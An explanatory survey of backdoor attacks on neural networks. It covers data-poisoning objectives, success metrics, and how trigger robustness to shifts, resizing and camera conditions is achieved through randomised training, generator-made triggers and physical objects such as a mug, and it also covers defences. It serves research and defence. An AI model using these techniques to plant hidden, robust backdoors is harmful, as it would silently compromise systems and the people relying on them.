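# Backdoor triggers that keep working when the input changes

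## What a backdoor trigger is and what can change around it

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a neural network while training it, or afterwards by editing its weights (the numbers that training sets). The behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a patch on an image, a pair of glasses, a sound or an odd word. On other inputs the network works normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers in this way in 2017. Most early backdoors used a fixed trigger, which looked the same and appeared in the same place in training and in use. Many of these failed when someone moved, resized or photographed the trigger. Much of the later research is about triggers that still work after such changes, and what defenders can do about them.

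### A small patch and a false label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) added a backdoor to a small image classifier that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. Most later work starts from this example.

In one experiment, researchers poisoned a network's training data, which means they added altered examples to it. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit up one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label, so that a 7 with a bright corner might be labeled 2. They then retrained the network on the originals and the copies together. They kept the network's structure the same, but in some runs they had to adjust settings such as the step size before the training error would settle. The network can fit both kinds of example by reading digits from their shape except when the corner is bright. Once the network is in use,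 anyone can activate the backdoor by lighting up the same pixels on a new image, which then gets the false label.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and even in the worst pairing the network gave the attacker's label to all but 0.09% of triggered images. They had also checked that the corner was dark in every ordinary image, so none of those images could activate the backdoor by accident.

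The same method worked on a detector of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs carrying a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence of how well the trigger works in the physical world. The researchers had also scaled each trigger in the training images to the size of its sign, so this trigger was already less fixed than the bright corner.

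### The training objective and the two scores

Write $f_w$ for a classifier with weights $w$. The trigger function $T$ takes a clean input and returns the same input with the trigger in it, and the target label $t$ is the answer the attacker wants. For a patch $p$, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, use the form

$$T(x) = (1-\alpha)\otimes x + \alpha\otimes p,$$

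where $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel and the mask $\alpha$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. If $\alpha$ is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, the patch replaces that square, as in BadNets. A small $\alpha$ across the whole image gives a faint overlay instead.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are. With a backdoor the loss has a clean term and a backdoor term:

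$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f_w(x),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{poisoned}}\big[\ell(f_w(T(x)),\,t)\big].$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and the second penalises any answer other than $t$ on a triggered one. In BadNets, the proportion of poisoned training data determines the balance $\lambda$ between them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, that ordinary training on a poisoned data set is the special case where $\lambda$ equals the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. A training set that is one-tenth poisoned therefore gives $\lambda = 1/9$. Their general version has a third term for how noticeable the poisoned images are, which BadNets leaves out.

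Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat the sum as two tasks for one network. The tasks conflict only on triggered inputs, which are rare in normal use, so performance on the clean task drops little. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that with $k$ poisoned examples among $n$, the error on clean data (measured against the best possible predictor) is at most $1/(1-k/n)$ times the error on the poisoned mixture, a factor of about 1.01 if 1% of the examples are poisoned. This ensures low error on clean data only if the learning algorithm fits the mixture well.

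Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the target label, but papers differ on which inputs to count. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set, including inputs that would receive the target label even without the trigger.

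Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a film-review classifier to call any review positive if it named the director Ed Wood. It did so for 98% of such test reviews, but an untampered classifier already called 53% of them positive, so an attack that did nothing would have scored 53%. The better definition of ASR counts only inputs that would not give the attacker's result without the backdoor. On that definition, an attack that did nothing would score zero, while this attack would score about 96% even if all its failures were among the 47% of reviews that the untampered classifier did not call positive.

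### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only supply data. Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). About 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%.

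The attacker in BadNets is much stronger. The user sends a network to an outside trainer and gets back trained weights. A dishonest trainer can change the data and the training settings, or set the weights directly, as long as the network keeps the agreed structure and passes the user's accuracy check. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe an attacker of intermediate strength, who tampers with the code that computes the loss but never sees the data or the resulting model.

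The attacker's access affects how they can make a trigger robust. An attacker who runs the training can alter the trigger at every step, or train a second network to produce triggers alongside the classifier. One who supplies only data has to include all the trigger's variations in the poisoned examples before training starts. The survey by Li and colleagues covers three situations, in which the user gets data, a training service or a whole model from a third party. In all three, the attacker has no control over how the user processes inputs before the model receives them.

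### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered to mislead a model whose training nobody tampered with. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's answer arbitrarily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy call such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker has to search for a weakness the model already has, usually by querying it many times or by following its gradients, which show how changing each pixel would shift the answer. A backdoor attacker instead picks a pattern and trains the model to respond to it.

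Backdoor triggers and adversarial patterns can look alike from the outside, because some adversarial patterns work on almost any image, as a BadNets patch does. They can be told apart by testing the same pattern on an honestly trained model. In one of the traffic-sign experiments by Gu and colleagues, the yellow square lowered the honestly trained detector's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, simply because it obscured part of the sign, while the backdoored detector's accuracy with the square was 1.3%.

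A backdoor attacker does not always need to control the test data. The Ed Wood backdoor, for example, is set off by any reviewer who happens to mention the director. TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, allows for triggers that occur naturally, as long as the attacker knows when they will be present. The trigger should also be rare, or false activations will reveal the backdoor. Backdoor attacks are still commonly distinguished by the control they require, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

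### What can change

Almost everything around a trigger can change between training and use, including the input that carries it. Chen and colleagues wanted one pair of reading glasses to activate the backdoor on different people and at different angles to the camera, while a different pair did not. Some backgrounds hide a trigger completely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, for example, that white pixels are useless as a trigger in photographs of the Arctic.

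The trigger itself may differ in position, size or appearance. Li and colleagues separate location from appearance by drawing the smallest box that covers the trigger in an image. The trigger's location is the position of the box's bottom right pixel, and its appearance is the colours and arrangement of its pixels inside the box. Resizing the image usually changes both.

When a trigger is photographed, the viewpoint, distance, lighting and sensor noise can all change how it looks, and a printed trigger may also come out in slightly wrong colours. A sound trigger is changed by the microphone, the room's echo and background noise. Software then changes the image or recording again. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) notes that users may modify images before prediction. Much of this is routine cropping, resizing or compression that isn't intended as a defence.

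In text, the main thing that can change is the wording. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a review classifier that answers "negative" whenever the letters "tq" appear, and clinical models with the triggers "mn" and "cf". A spelling checker or a paraphrase could easily remove such a string, but a trigger that is a person's name would survive more often.

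### Robustness as an average over conditions

To compare triggers under changes like these, let a condition $c$ be a function that turns a triggered input into what the model finally receives, such as "shift by three pixels" or "print, then photograph from two metres". Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over conditions. The robustness of the trigger is its expected success:

$$R(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f_w(c(T(x))) = t\}\Big].$$

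The bracket is 1 when the model gives the target label and 0 otherwise, and $x$ runs over inputs that would not receive that label without the trigger. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the condition "change nothing", $R$ is the ordinary ASR. If the trigger moves while the picture stays still, the change is part of $T$, and the average is over versions of $T$ instead. Researchers estimate $R$ by drawing many conditions at random and counting successes.

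The formula follows one used for adversarial examples in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Chen and colleagues proposed something similar for backdoors in the same year. They defined success over all the inputs a trigger can generate, but did not specify how much weight each input should get.

That weighting determines the result, so a robustness figure means little without its distribution. On one network, a left-right symmetrical trigger that Li and colleagues tested was robust to flipping but not to shrinking and padding. Its ASR was 95.7% after a mirror flip, but 3.7% after the test image was shrunk by four pixels, with blank padding placed at random around it.

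Nobody knows the true distribution of physical conditions. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this and used an approximation that included camera noise, lighting and printing errors. Their 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle, as intended, in 82 of 100 photographs. A baseball made by the same method was classified as an espresso, its intended target, in 59. They also found that a wider distribution generally required a larger alteration of the object. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) focuses on this trade-off between success and the range of transformations.

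An average success rate can also hide wide variation. In simulation, 200 of Athalye and colleagues' altered objects succeeded from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, but the standard deviation was 21.7 points and some objects did far worse than the mean. A trigger that averages 80% might work 80% of the time from every angle, or always from the front and never from the side, and these are different risks for someone guarding a door.

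### Retraining, and why defenders care

Robustness in this sense means that the trigger keeps working when the input changes but the model stays the same. Whether a backdoor survives retraining is a separate question. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their backdoored US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, whereas the accuracy of a network retrained from a model without a backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form, as a loss of accuracy. The test did not measure whether the trigger would still work if it were moved, and a trigger that works from every camera angle may still stop working after retraining.

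Defenders study robust triggers because tests on fixed patterns can understate the risk. According to NIST, most defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. Trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that activates a suspected backdoor, typically assumes that the pattern sits in one place. Simpler defences can also seem more effective than they are when tested only on fixed triggers. When Li and colleagues shrank and padded each test image before classifying it, the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets patch fell from 100% to 1.6%. After they trained the backdoor on randomly flipped and shrunken images, the ASR was 100% under the same defence.

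## Why a fixed trigger fails when it moves, and how training under random transformations repairs it

A backdoored network is often trained with the trigger in only one place. If the patch sits in the bottom right corner of every poisoned training image, the training objective does not constrain how the network responds to the same patch three pixels further left. Many networks then classify the image as if the patch were absent. An attacker can fix this by randomly moving, resizing or distorting the poisoned images during training.

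### A patch three pixels out of place

Li and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2020 and reported it in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, to train VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Both are convolutional networks, which find visual features by sliding small filters across the picture. A quarter of the training images had the attacker's label and a 3-by-3-pixel square of black and grey in the bottom right corner. The researchers also cropped images at random, which is routine in training, but they added the square after cropping, so it never moved.

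With the square in its corner, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. When Li and colleagues moved it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, the ASR fell below 50%. With the square left in place, darkening its grey pixels also cut the ASR sharply, but brightening them made no difference. The researchers did not draw a general rule from this, because a trigger's appearance can change in so many ways.

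An earlier experiment showed a similar asymmetry. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained networks on a faint trigger and then tested them with the same pattern at full strength. Wherever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength trigger had an ASR of almost 100%. Strengthening a correctly placed trigger therefore seems safe for the attacker, unlike moving it.

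Li and colleagues also looked at which pixels most influenced the network's answer. When the square was in its usual place, these pixels lay mostly on the square. When the researchers shrank the image, which displaced the square, the most influential pixels lay on the object in the photograph instead. The researchers then traced which internal parts of the network mattered most for each of 100 test images. The network used much the same parts for images with a displaced trigger as for clean images, so it was treating the triggered images as ordinary pictures.

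### Flipping or shrinking the picture as a defence

A user who doesn't know where a trigger is can still move it by transforming the whole image before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried this with the mirror flip and the shrinking and padding described earlier. On VGG-19, flipping cut the ASR of the BadNets patch from 100% to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The four-pixel shrink was about as effective but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. Neither transformation needs any training, whereas Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger inversion defence, took about 30,000 seconds on the same network.

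Counting positions roughly predicts the effect of shrinking. An image shrunk by two pixels fits into the original frame in nine ways, and only one puts the corner patch back in its corner. If the network responded only to that placement, the ASR would be 11%. The measured figures were 22.7% on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34, so a patch one pixel away probably still worked some of the time. A four-pixel shrink leaves 25 placements, which would give 4%, but the measured figures were about 1.5%. This shrink also reduces the patch from 3 pixels across to about 2.6, which may be why even the right placement often failed.

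The symmetrical trigger that survived flipping is its own mirror image. Turner and colleagues designed it to withstand data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping that ordinary training uses to add variety to images. In their setting, augmentation happened after the poisoning, so it could move a corner patch or cut it off. They therefore put a copy of the pattern in each corner, turned so that a flip left the whole trigger unchanged, and at least one copy survived any crop. When they tested this on the "frog" class, augmentation made the one-corner trigger almost useless but made the four-corner one more effective. They suspect that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger.

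Adding noise was a poor defence in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. The strongest noise lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-34 to 36.4%, but the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 100%. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the whole image, which like noise does not move the patch, also left the ASR at 100%.

### A face recognition model that tolerated more

Larger models do not show the full sensitivity seen with such tiny pictures. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) studied a face recognition network that could recognise 2,622 people. Other researchers had already planted a backdoor in it, using a patterned square they had optimised for the network as the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme altered the square in controlled steps before pasting it onto each photograph, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The unaltered trigger had an ASR of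 89%.

Moving the square and covering part of it did the most damage. Shrinking it hurt much more than enlarging it, and sharpening or softening it had almost no effect. Some changes helped, including more contrast, more opacity and a shift towards the centre of the picture. The upper left and inner parts of the square mattered more than the rest. Changes too small to see never brought the ASR below 50%, so this backdoor was much more robust than the 3 by 3 patch, possibly in part because its trigger was optimised.

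Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the square beside their faces, in positions marked on a webcam screen. The printed triggers succeeded about as often as digital ones in the same positions, although the network's confidence was generally lower. Because the volunteers were guided into position, this was a less demanding test than one with a stranger walking past a camera.

The second model, which guessed people's ages, had a high baseline, like the Ed Wood review classifier, and gave the attacker's answer for at least 40% of the faces even when the trigger was completely hidden. The original model was right only about 55% of the time, and after the poisoning almost all its mistakes became the target label.

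Pasquini and Böhme suggested testing whether transforming triggers during poisoning would prevent these losses. Li and colleagues were working on the same question that year.

### How much depends on the network

Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, can be far less sensitive to position. A transformer cuts the picture into square tiles and compares every tile with every other one. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a trigger at one location and measured the ASR at every location. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged about 10% over 900 positions. A clean network would also give the target label to roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 images, because there are ten equally common classes. If the count included images that already belonged to the target class, the displaced trigger had no effect.

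In a vision transformer, a trigger trained at the centre had an average success rate of 79.8% across 196 positions when it was added faintly to the picture, and 99.3% when it replaced the pixels underneath. It was weakest in the four corners. A faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only along the same row and column of tiles. Every shift was by whole tiles, so the test did not cover triggers split between two tiles.

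Not every trigger spreads like this in a transformer, either. In the same paper, an ordinary BadNets patch on vision transformers had an average attack success rate of 1.2% to 14.5% over all positions, depending on the data set.

Results for other recent models are mixed too. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) tested models that outline an object throughout a video after the user points to it. Small random shifts of the trigger lowered the ASR only from 91.8% to 90.0%. Halving the trigger's size lowered the ASR to 76.4%, and covering three quarters of the trigger lowered it to 68.1%. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports that when the camera was at an angle or the sticker was off centre, printed BadNets stickers lost much of their effect on models that match images with text.

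### Training on random transformations

The repair changes the backdoor term of the training objective. As before, $T$ adds the trigger, $t$ is the target label, and a condition $c$ is a change such as "shrink by two pixels and place at random". The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of conditions and trains the network to succeed on average over it:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_w(x),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_w(c(T(x))),\,t)\big].$$

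Only the inner average is new. It closely resembles the robustness score $R(\mathcal{D})$, but it averages a smooth loss instead of counting successes, because training requires a quantity that changes gradually with the weights. An attacker rarely knows which transformations a user will apply, so Li and colleagues built $\mathcal{D}$ from common transformations, set a maximum size for each, and applied them one after another.

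Computing the inner average exactly would require running every poisoned image through the network under every condition. Li and colleagues instead drew one condition at random each time they used a poisoned image. Each draw gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average and of the direction in which to move the weights, so the errors tend to cancel over many training steps.

The numbers in their experiment make it clear why one draw is enough. They combined a random flip with a random shrink of up to four pixels. Suppose the shrink is always a whole number of pixels. An image that is $s$ pixels smaller fits into the frame in $(s+1)^2$ ways, so shrinks of 0 to 4 pixels give

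$$1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55$$

placements, or 110 with the mirror images. The exact average would need 110 versions of each poisoned image in every pass through the data, while sampling needs one. If the five shrinks are equally likely, and so are the placements within each, a given four-pixel placement facing a given way comes up once in $5 \times 25 \times 2 = 250$ draws. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set is 12,500 images. The network therefore sees that placement about 50 times in each pass, on different pictures, even though each picture appears in only one version.

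This training could have accidentally created a second trigger. Shrinking leaves a black border, and if only poisoned images had borders, the network could learn to associate borders with the target label. The user's own shrinking would then activate the backdoor, and the attack would look robust even if the network no longer recognised the original trigger. Li and colleagues ruled this out by also transforming the clean training images when they tested the repaired attacks against these defences.

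They repaired three attacks this way. The first used the BadNets patch, and the second used a faint version of it. The third, the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues, poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels look correct. It also makes those images harder to recognise, because otherwise the network could classify them without the trigger. The table gives the ASR on VGG-19, in per cent, after ordinary training and after training with random transformations.

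| Trigger | Image unaltered | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0 → 100.0 | 1.1 → 100.0 | 22.7 → 100.0 | 1.6 → 100.0 |
| Faint patch | 100.0 → 99.9 | 0.9 → 99.9 | 40.8 → 100.0 | 1.8 → 98.7 |
| Label-consistent, symmetrical | 95.6 → 86.0 | 95.7 → 86.3 | 67.1 → 97.2 | 3.7 → 90.9 |

The repair worked nearly perfectly for the two patches, without weakening them on unaltered images. The label-consistent attack lost almost ten points on unaltered images, although only about two on ResNet-34. Li and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the number of poisoned images. This attack poisoned a quarter of a single class, or 1,250 images, so by the same arithmetic each four-pixel placement would appear about five times per pass instead of 50. This could plausibly weaken the backdoor, but it doesn't explain why the trigger worked better on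 shrunken images than on unaltered ones.

Li and colleagues also printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. They show only a handful of these photographs. The network trained with random transformations gave the target label for all of them, and the ordinary BadNets network gave it for none.

### Simulating a camera

Flips and shrinks are a crude model of what happens in front of a camera. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) simulated five physical changes while training a face recognition network. They resized the poisoned photographs to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original to imitate distance, turned the face to the side or up and down, rotated the picture, changed its brightness and added noise. The idea came from work on adversarial examples, including Expectation over Transformation,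 a method by Athalye and colleagues. According to Xue and colleagues, earlier tests of worn triggers by Wenger and colleagues used only people facing the camera at a suitable distance.

In each round of training, every poisoned photograph had a 50% chance of being left unchanged, so $\mathcal{D}$ assigns probability 1/2 to the identity transformation. This protects the trigger's performance on photographs that haven't been transformed.

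The training set held 10,000 photographs of 100 people, and poisoning 50 of the photographs (0.5%) was enough to implant the backdoor. The researchers then photographed an attacker wearing the trigger under easy and difficult conditions. Under difficult conditions, training with simulated changes raised the average attack success rate from 11% to 82% for a black triangle on the forehead, from 5% to 78% for a black square on the forehead, from 9% to 79% for black-framed glasses, and from 10% to 75% for a square on the chin. Under easy conditions, the simulated changes did not lower the success rate, and the rate for the forehead square rose from 91% to 99%.

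Each average comes from only five runs of 20 photographs, and the runs with the triangle ranged from 60% to 95%. The gap is still too large to be chance. Using more poisoned photographs also did not make up for missing variety. With 50 poisoned photographs and one chosen target person, the ASR under difficult conditions was 90% with the simulated changes and 15% without them.

Xue and colleagues describe an attacker who only poisons data, but applying new random transformations to the photographs in every training round requires control of the training. Without it, an attacker who poisons 50 photographs can include at most 50 variations.

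The same kind of objective works when the attacker never touches the victim's training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who overwrites a narrow strip of a finished network with a small detector trained separately. They trained the detector to output zero on clean images and a large number $a$ on triggered ones:

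$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[g_v(x)^2 + \lambda\,\big(g_v(c(T(x))) - a\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $g_v$ is the detector with weights $v$, and $c$ is a fresh random combination of brightening, shifting, rotating, scaling and changing perspective. The robustness then comes from the detector, however the rest of the network was trained.

### A mug anywhere in the picture

Most of these tests sample a few changes and leave much of the picture unexamined. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured success across the whole image, in a system that finds and labels several objects at once. Their detector, DETR, passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. They slid the trigger over images of 640 by 640 pixels in steps of 50, which gives 12 rows of 12 positions, and averaged the results:

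$$\overline{\text{ASR}} = \frac{1}{144}\sum_{i=1}^{144}\text{ASR}_i.$$

This is the robustness score with equal weight on each of 144 locations.

DETR was very sensitive to the trigger's location, despite its transformer. In preliminary tests, triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide trained in the top left corner had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 4% over the whole image. Alternating between two training locations raised the average for a 50-pixel trigger from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair, but success stayed concentrated near those two locations. Changing the trigger's size also lowered the ASR. A 50-pixel trigger that replaced the pixels beneath it had an ASR of 87% at its trained size, about 70% at twice that width, and under 10% at 10 pixels.

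For the full method, they photographed a mug from many sides and pasted it into the training images. Each poisoned image got the mug at a random size and place, and the viewing angle changed with each pass through the data. They limited the mug's size at both ends because a very small mug would disappear as the network reduced the image's resolution, and a very large one would hide the objects. They then compared the result with a BadNets patch trained only in the top left corner, for six attack goals. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent for triggers 50 pixels wide.

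| What the attacker wants | Patch, top left | Patch, average of 144 places | Mug, top left | Mug, average of 144 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object labelled "person" | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Every object given a wrong label | 84.8 | 7.3 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Invented objects of a chosen class | 100.0 | 27.4 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Invented objects of any class | 100.0 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
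| All objects missed | 96.7 | 16.2 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| Objects of one class missed | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Average | 94.4 | 20.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 |

The mug was more than four times as successful as the patch over the whole picture, although the two would look equally good if tested only in the top left corner. The patch's 4.5% in the first row is what it would score if it worked at seven or eight of the 144 places as well as it does in its own corner, and failed everywhere else. A mug 70 pixels wide still averaged 87.4% over the six goals.

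The comparison changes the object, its place, its size and its viewing angle together, so it cannot separate their effects. The gain also came with somewhat worse ordinary detection. On a standard accuracy score for detectors, the clean model reached 72.2, while the models with the mug backdoor averaged about 69.9 and those with the patch about 71.0. The lowest score was 64.4, for the mug model that reported nonexistent objects of any class.

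These experiments favor the attacker. Liu and colleagues assumed full control of the training and poisoned 30% of the images for the mislabelling goals and 70% for the disappearance goals. During testing, they also pasted in real photographs of the mug digitally, so the mug was never filmed in a scene with the objects it was supposed to affect.

One side experiment added a very weak pattern to the images instead of replacing pixels, and the pattern seemed to work as a trigger at almost every location. But the detector labelled only 40% to 60% of objects correctly in clean images, compared with over 90% before. Because it could not pick out the weak pattern, it had begun to associate ordinary objects with the target label. A high average success rate across locations therefore means little unless the model still behaves normally without the trigger.

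### Changes nobody simulated

Training under random transformations makes a trigger robust to the distribution the attacker chose, and the world may supply a different one. Suppose a share $q$ of real conditions lies outside the simulated range. The overall success rate is then

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{in}} + q\,R_{\text{out}},$$

and training acts directly only on $R_{\text{in}}$. If the trigger works 95% of the time inside the range and 5% outside it, and 30% of real conditions fall outside, it works 68% of the time overall. Some robustness may carry over to nearby conditions, but the objective doesn't require it.

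*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* found that triggers repaired by training with shrinks of up to four pixels kept a high ASR when the user shrank the image by four pixels or less, but the ASR dropped sharply beyond that. The attacker can train on a wider range, which had little downside for the BadNets and faint patches. For the label-consistent attack, which has fewer poisoned images, a wider range lowered the ASR even on unaltered pictures.

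The random transformations used in training can also leave out whole kinds of change. Xue and colleagues simulated distance, angle, rotation, brightness and noise, but not a hand or a strand of hair across the trigger. Partial covering was among the most damaging changes in Pasquini and Böhme's tests. The mug training varied position, size and viewpoint, but left out shadows and objects in front of the mug.

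To defend against such a trigger, Li and colleagues conclude that a user should shrink the image by more than the attacker allowed for. But the user can only guess how much that is, and shrinking by four pixels already lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy by more than four percentage points.

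## Triggers sampled from a distribution or a generator network

The triggers described so far keep the same basic appearance. An attacker can also change the trigger every time, by drawing its pixels at random or by training a second network to produce it.

Papers on such triggers use "distribution" in three senses. It can mean what the attacker draws triggers from, for example by choosing a random number for every pixel of a patch. It can mean ordinary data, as when researchers call a trigger "in-distribution" because it looks like a normal input. A patch of random static comes from a distribution in the first sense but is not "in-distribution" among photographs, because it looks nothing like one. The word can also mean all the patterns that activate a finished model, including patterns the attacker never used. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a defence that tries to recover that whole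 set.

### Random patches in random places

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) presents three backdoors with changing triggers for image classifiers. In the simplest, Random Backdoor, the attacker generates a new small square of random values each time, drawn uniformly from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and pastes it into the picture at a place chosen at random from a short list.

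Let $p$ be the patch and let the mask $\kappa$ be 1 inside the chosen square and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image is

$$A(x,p,\kappa) = \kappa\otimes p + (1-\kappa)\otimes x,$$

which is the patch formula from BadNets, except that $p$ and $\kappa$ now vary. For a target label $t$, the backdoor should satisfy

$$f_w(A(x,p,\kappa)) = t \quad\text{for every image } x,\ \text{every } p\in\mathcal{P}\ \text{and every } \kappa\in\mathcal{K},$$

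where $\mathcal{P}$ holds all possible patches and $\mathcal{K}$ the allowed places. Training only approximates this, because it uses a sample of the patches.

Random Backdoor needs a separate set of locations $\mathcal{K}_i$ for each target label to let an attacker choose among several labels when using the backdoor. If two labels shared a location, the same patch there on the same picture would have to produce both labels, but a classifier returns only one. Salem and colleagues therefore divided the picture into non-overlapping regions, one per label, and moved the patch only up and down within its region.

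### What the network can learn from patches that never repeat

A colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels has $5\times5\times3 = 75$ values, each with 256 brightness levels, so there are $256^{75}$, or about $4\times10^{180}$, possible patches. An attacker who put a fresh patch on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 100 passes would use 5 million of them, with practically no chance of a repeat. The patches would also be dissimilar, since two random values differ by a third of the full range on average. The network therefore has to learn a rule that covers patches it has never seen, rather than memorise a pattern.

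The network could recognise a random patch in several ways. It could respond to noise, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph but not in a random patch. It could also respond to the patch's straight edges, or to its average colour, which is always close to mid-grey. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the network could use an even simpler rule and respond to any brightness in the corners, which are otherwise black.

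A model that responds to static might also react to a patch of gravel, and one that responds to edges might react to any square sticker. Salem and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the most influential parts of an image, and found that their models relied mainly on the trigger when there was one. This does not show which property of the trigger patch mattered. That would require testing patches that each lack one property, such as a smooth grey square.

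### Training a generator together with the classifier

Random patches have no connection to the classifier, so nothing steers them towards patterns that it learns easily. The second design, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), adds a small trigger generator $g_\theta$, which turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a patch. In each round of training, the attacker generates a batch of patches, pastes them into clean images at random places, and adjusts both networks to lower

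$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,z,\kappa}\big[\ell(f_w(A(x,g_\theta(z),\kappa)),t)\big].$$

This is the earlier training objective with equal weight on its two terms, but the second term now also trains the generator to make patches that the classifier easily links to the target label. Salem and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator competes with a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated samples from real ones. In BaN, the generator and classifier do not compete, because both are trained to lower the same loss.

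With several target labels, the second term becomes a sum over labels. BaN still needs a separate region for each label, because its generator has no information about the target label and may produce the same patch for any of them.

The third design, conditional BaN or c-BaN, removes this restriction by giving the generator the target label as a second input. The condition becomes

$$f_w(A(x,g_\theta(z,i),\kappa)) = i \quad\text{for every } x,\ z,\ \text{label } i\ \text{and } \kappa\in\mathcal{K}.$$

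Patches for all labels can now appear in the same places, but those for different labels must look different enough for the classifier to tell them apart.

### Near-perfect success, with limits on size and place

All three designs had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that Salem and colleagues sorted into eight classes. They included test images already in the target class when calculating the ASR, but this makes no difference at 100%.

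The backdoors had little effect on clean accuracy. With every label as a possible target, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% for Random Backdoor, 92.1% for BaN and 92% for c-BaN, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. On MNIST it was 98% or 99%, compared with 99%. On CelebA, where a clean model reached only 70%, Random Backdoor and BaN scored about two points higher, perhaps because the extra variety in training reduced overfitting.

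The attack needed many triggered images. On MNIST, c-BaN reached an ASR of 100% with triggers in 30% of the training data, and a lower ASR with fewer triggered images. Patches of 5 by 5 pixels worked perfectly, while smaller ones were harder for the network to learn and lowered clean accuracy.

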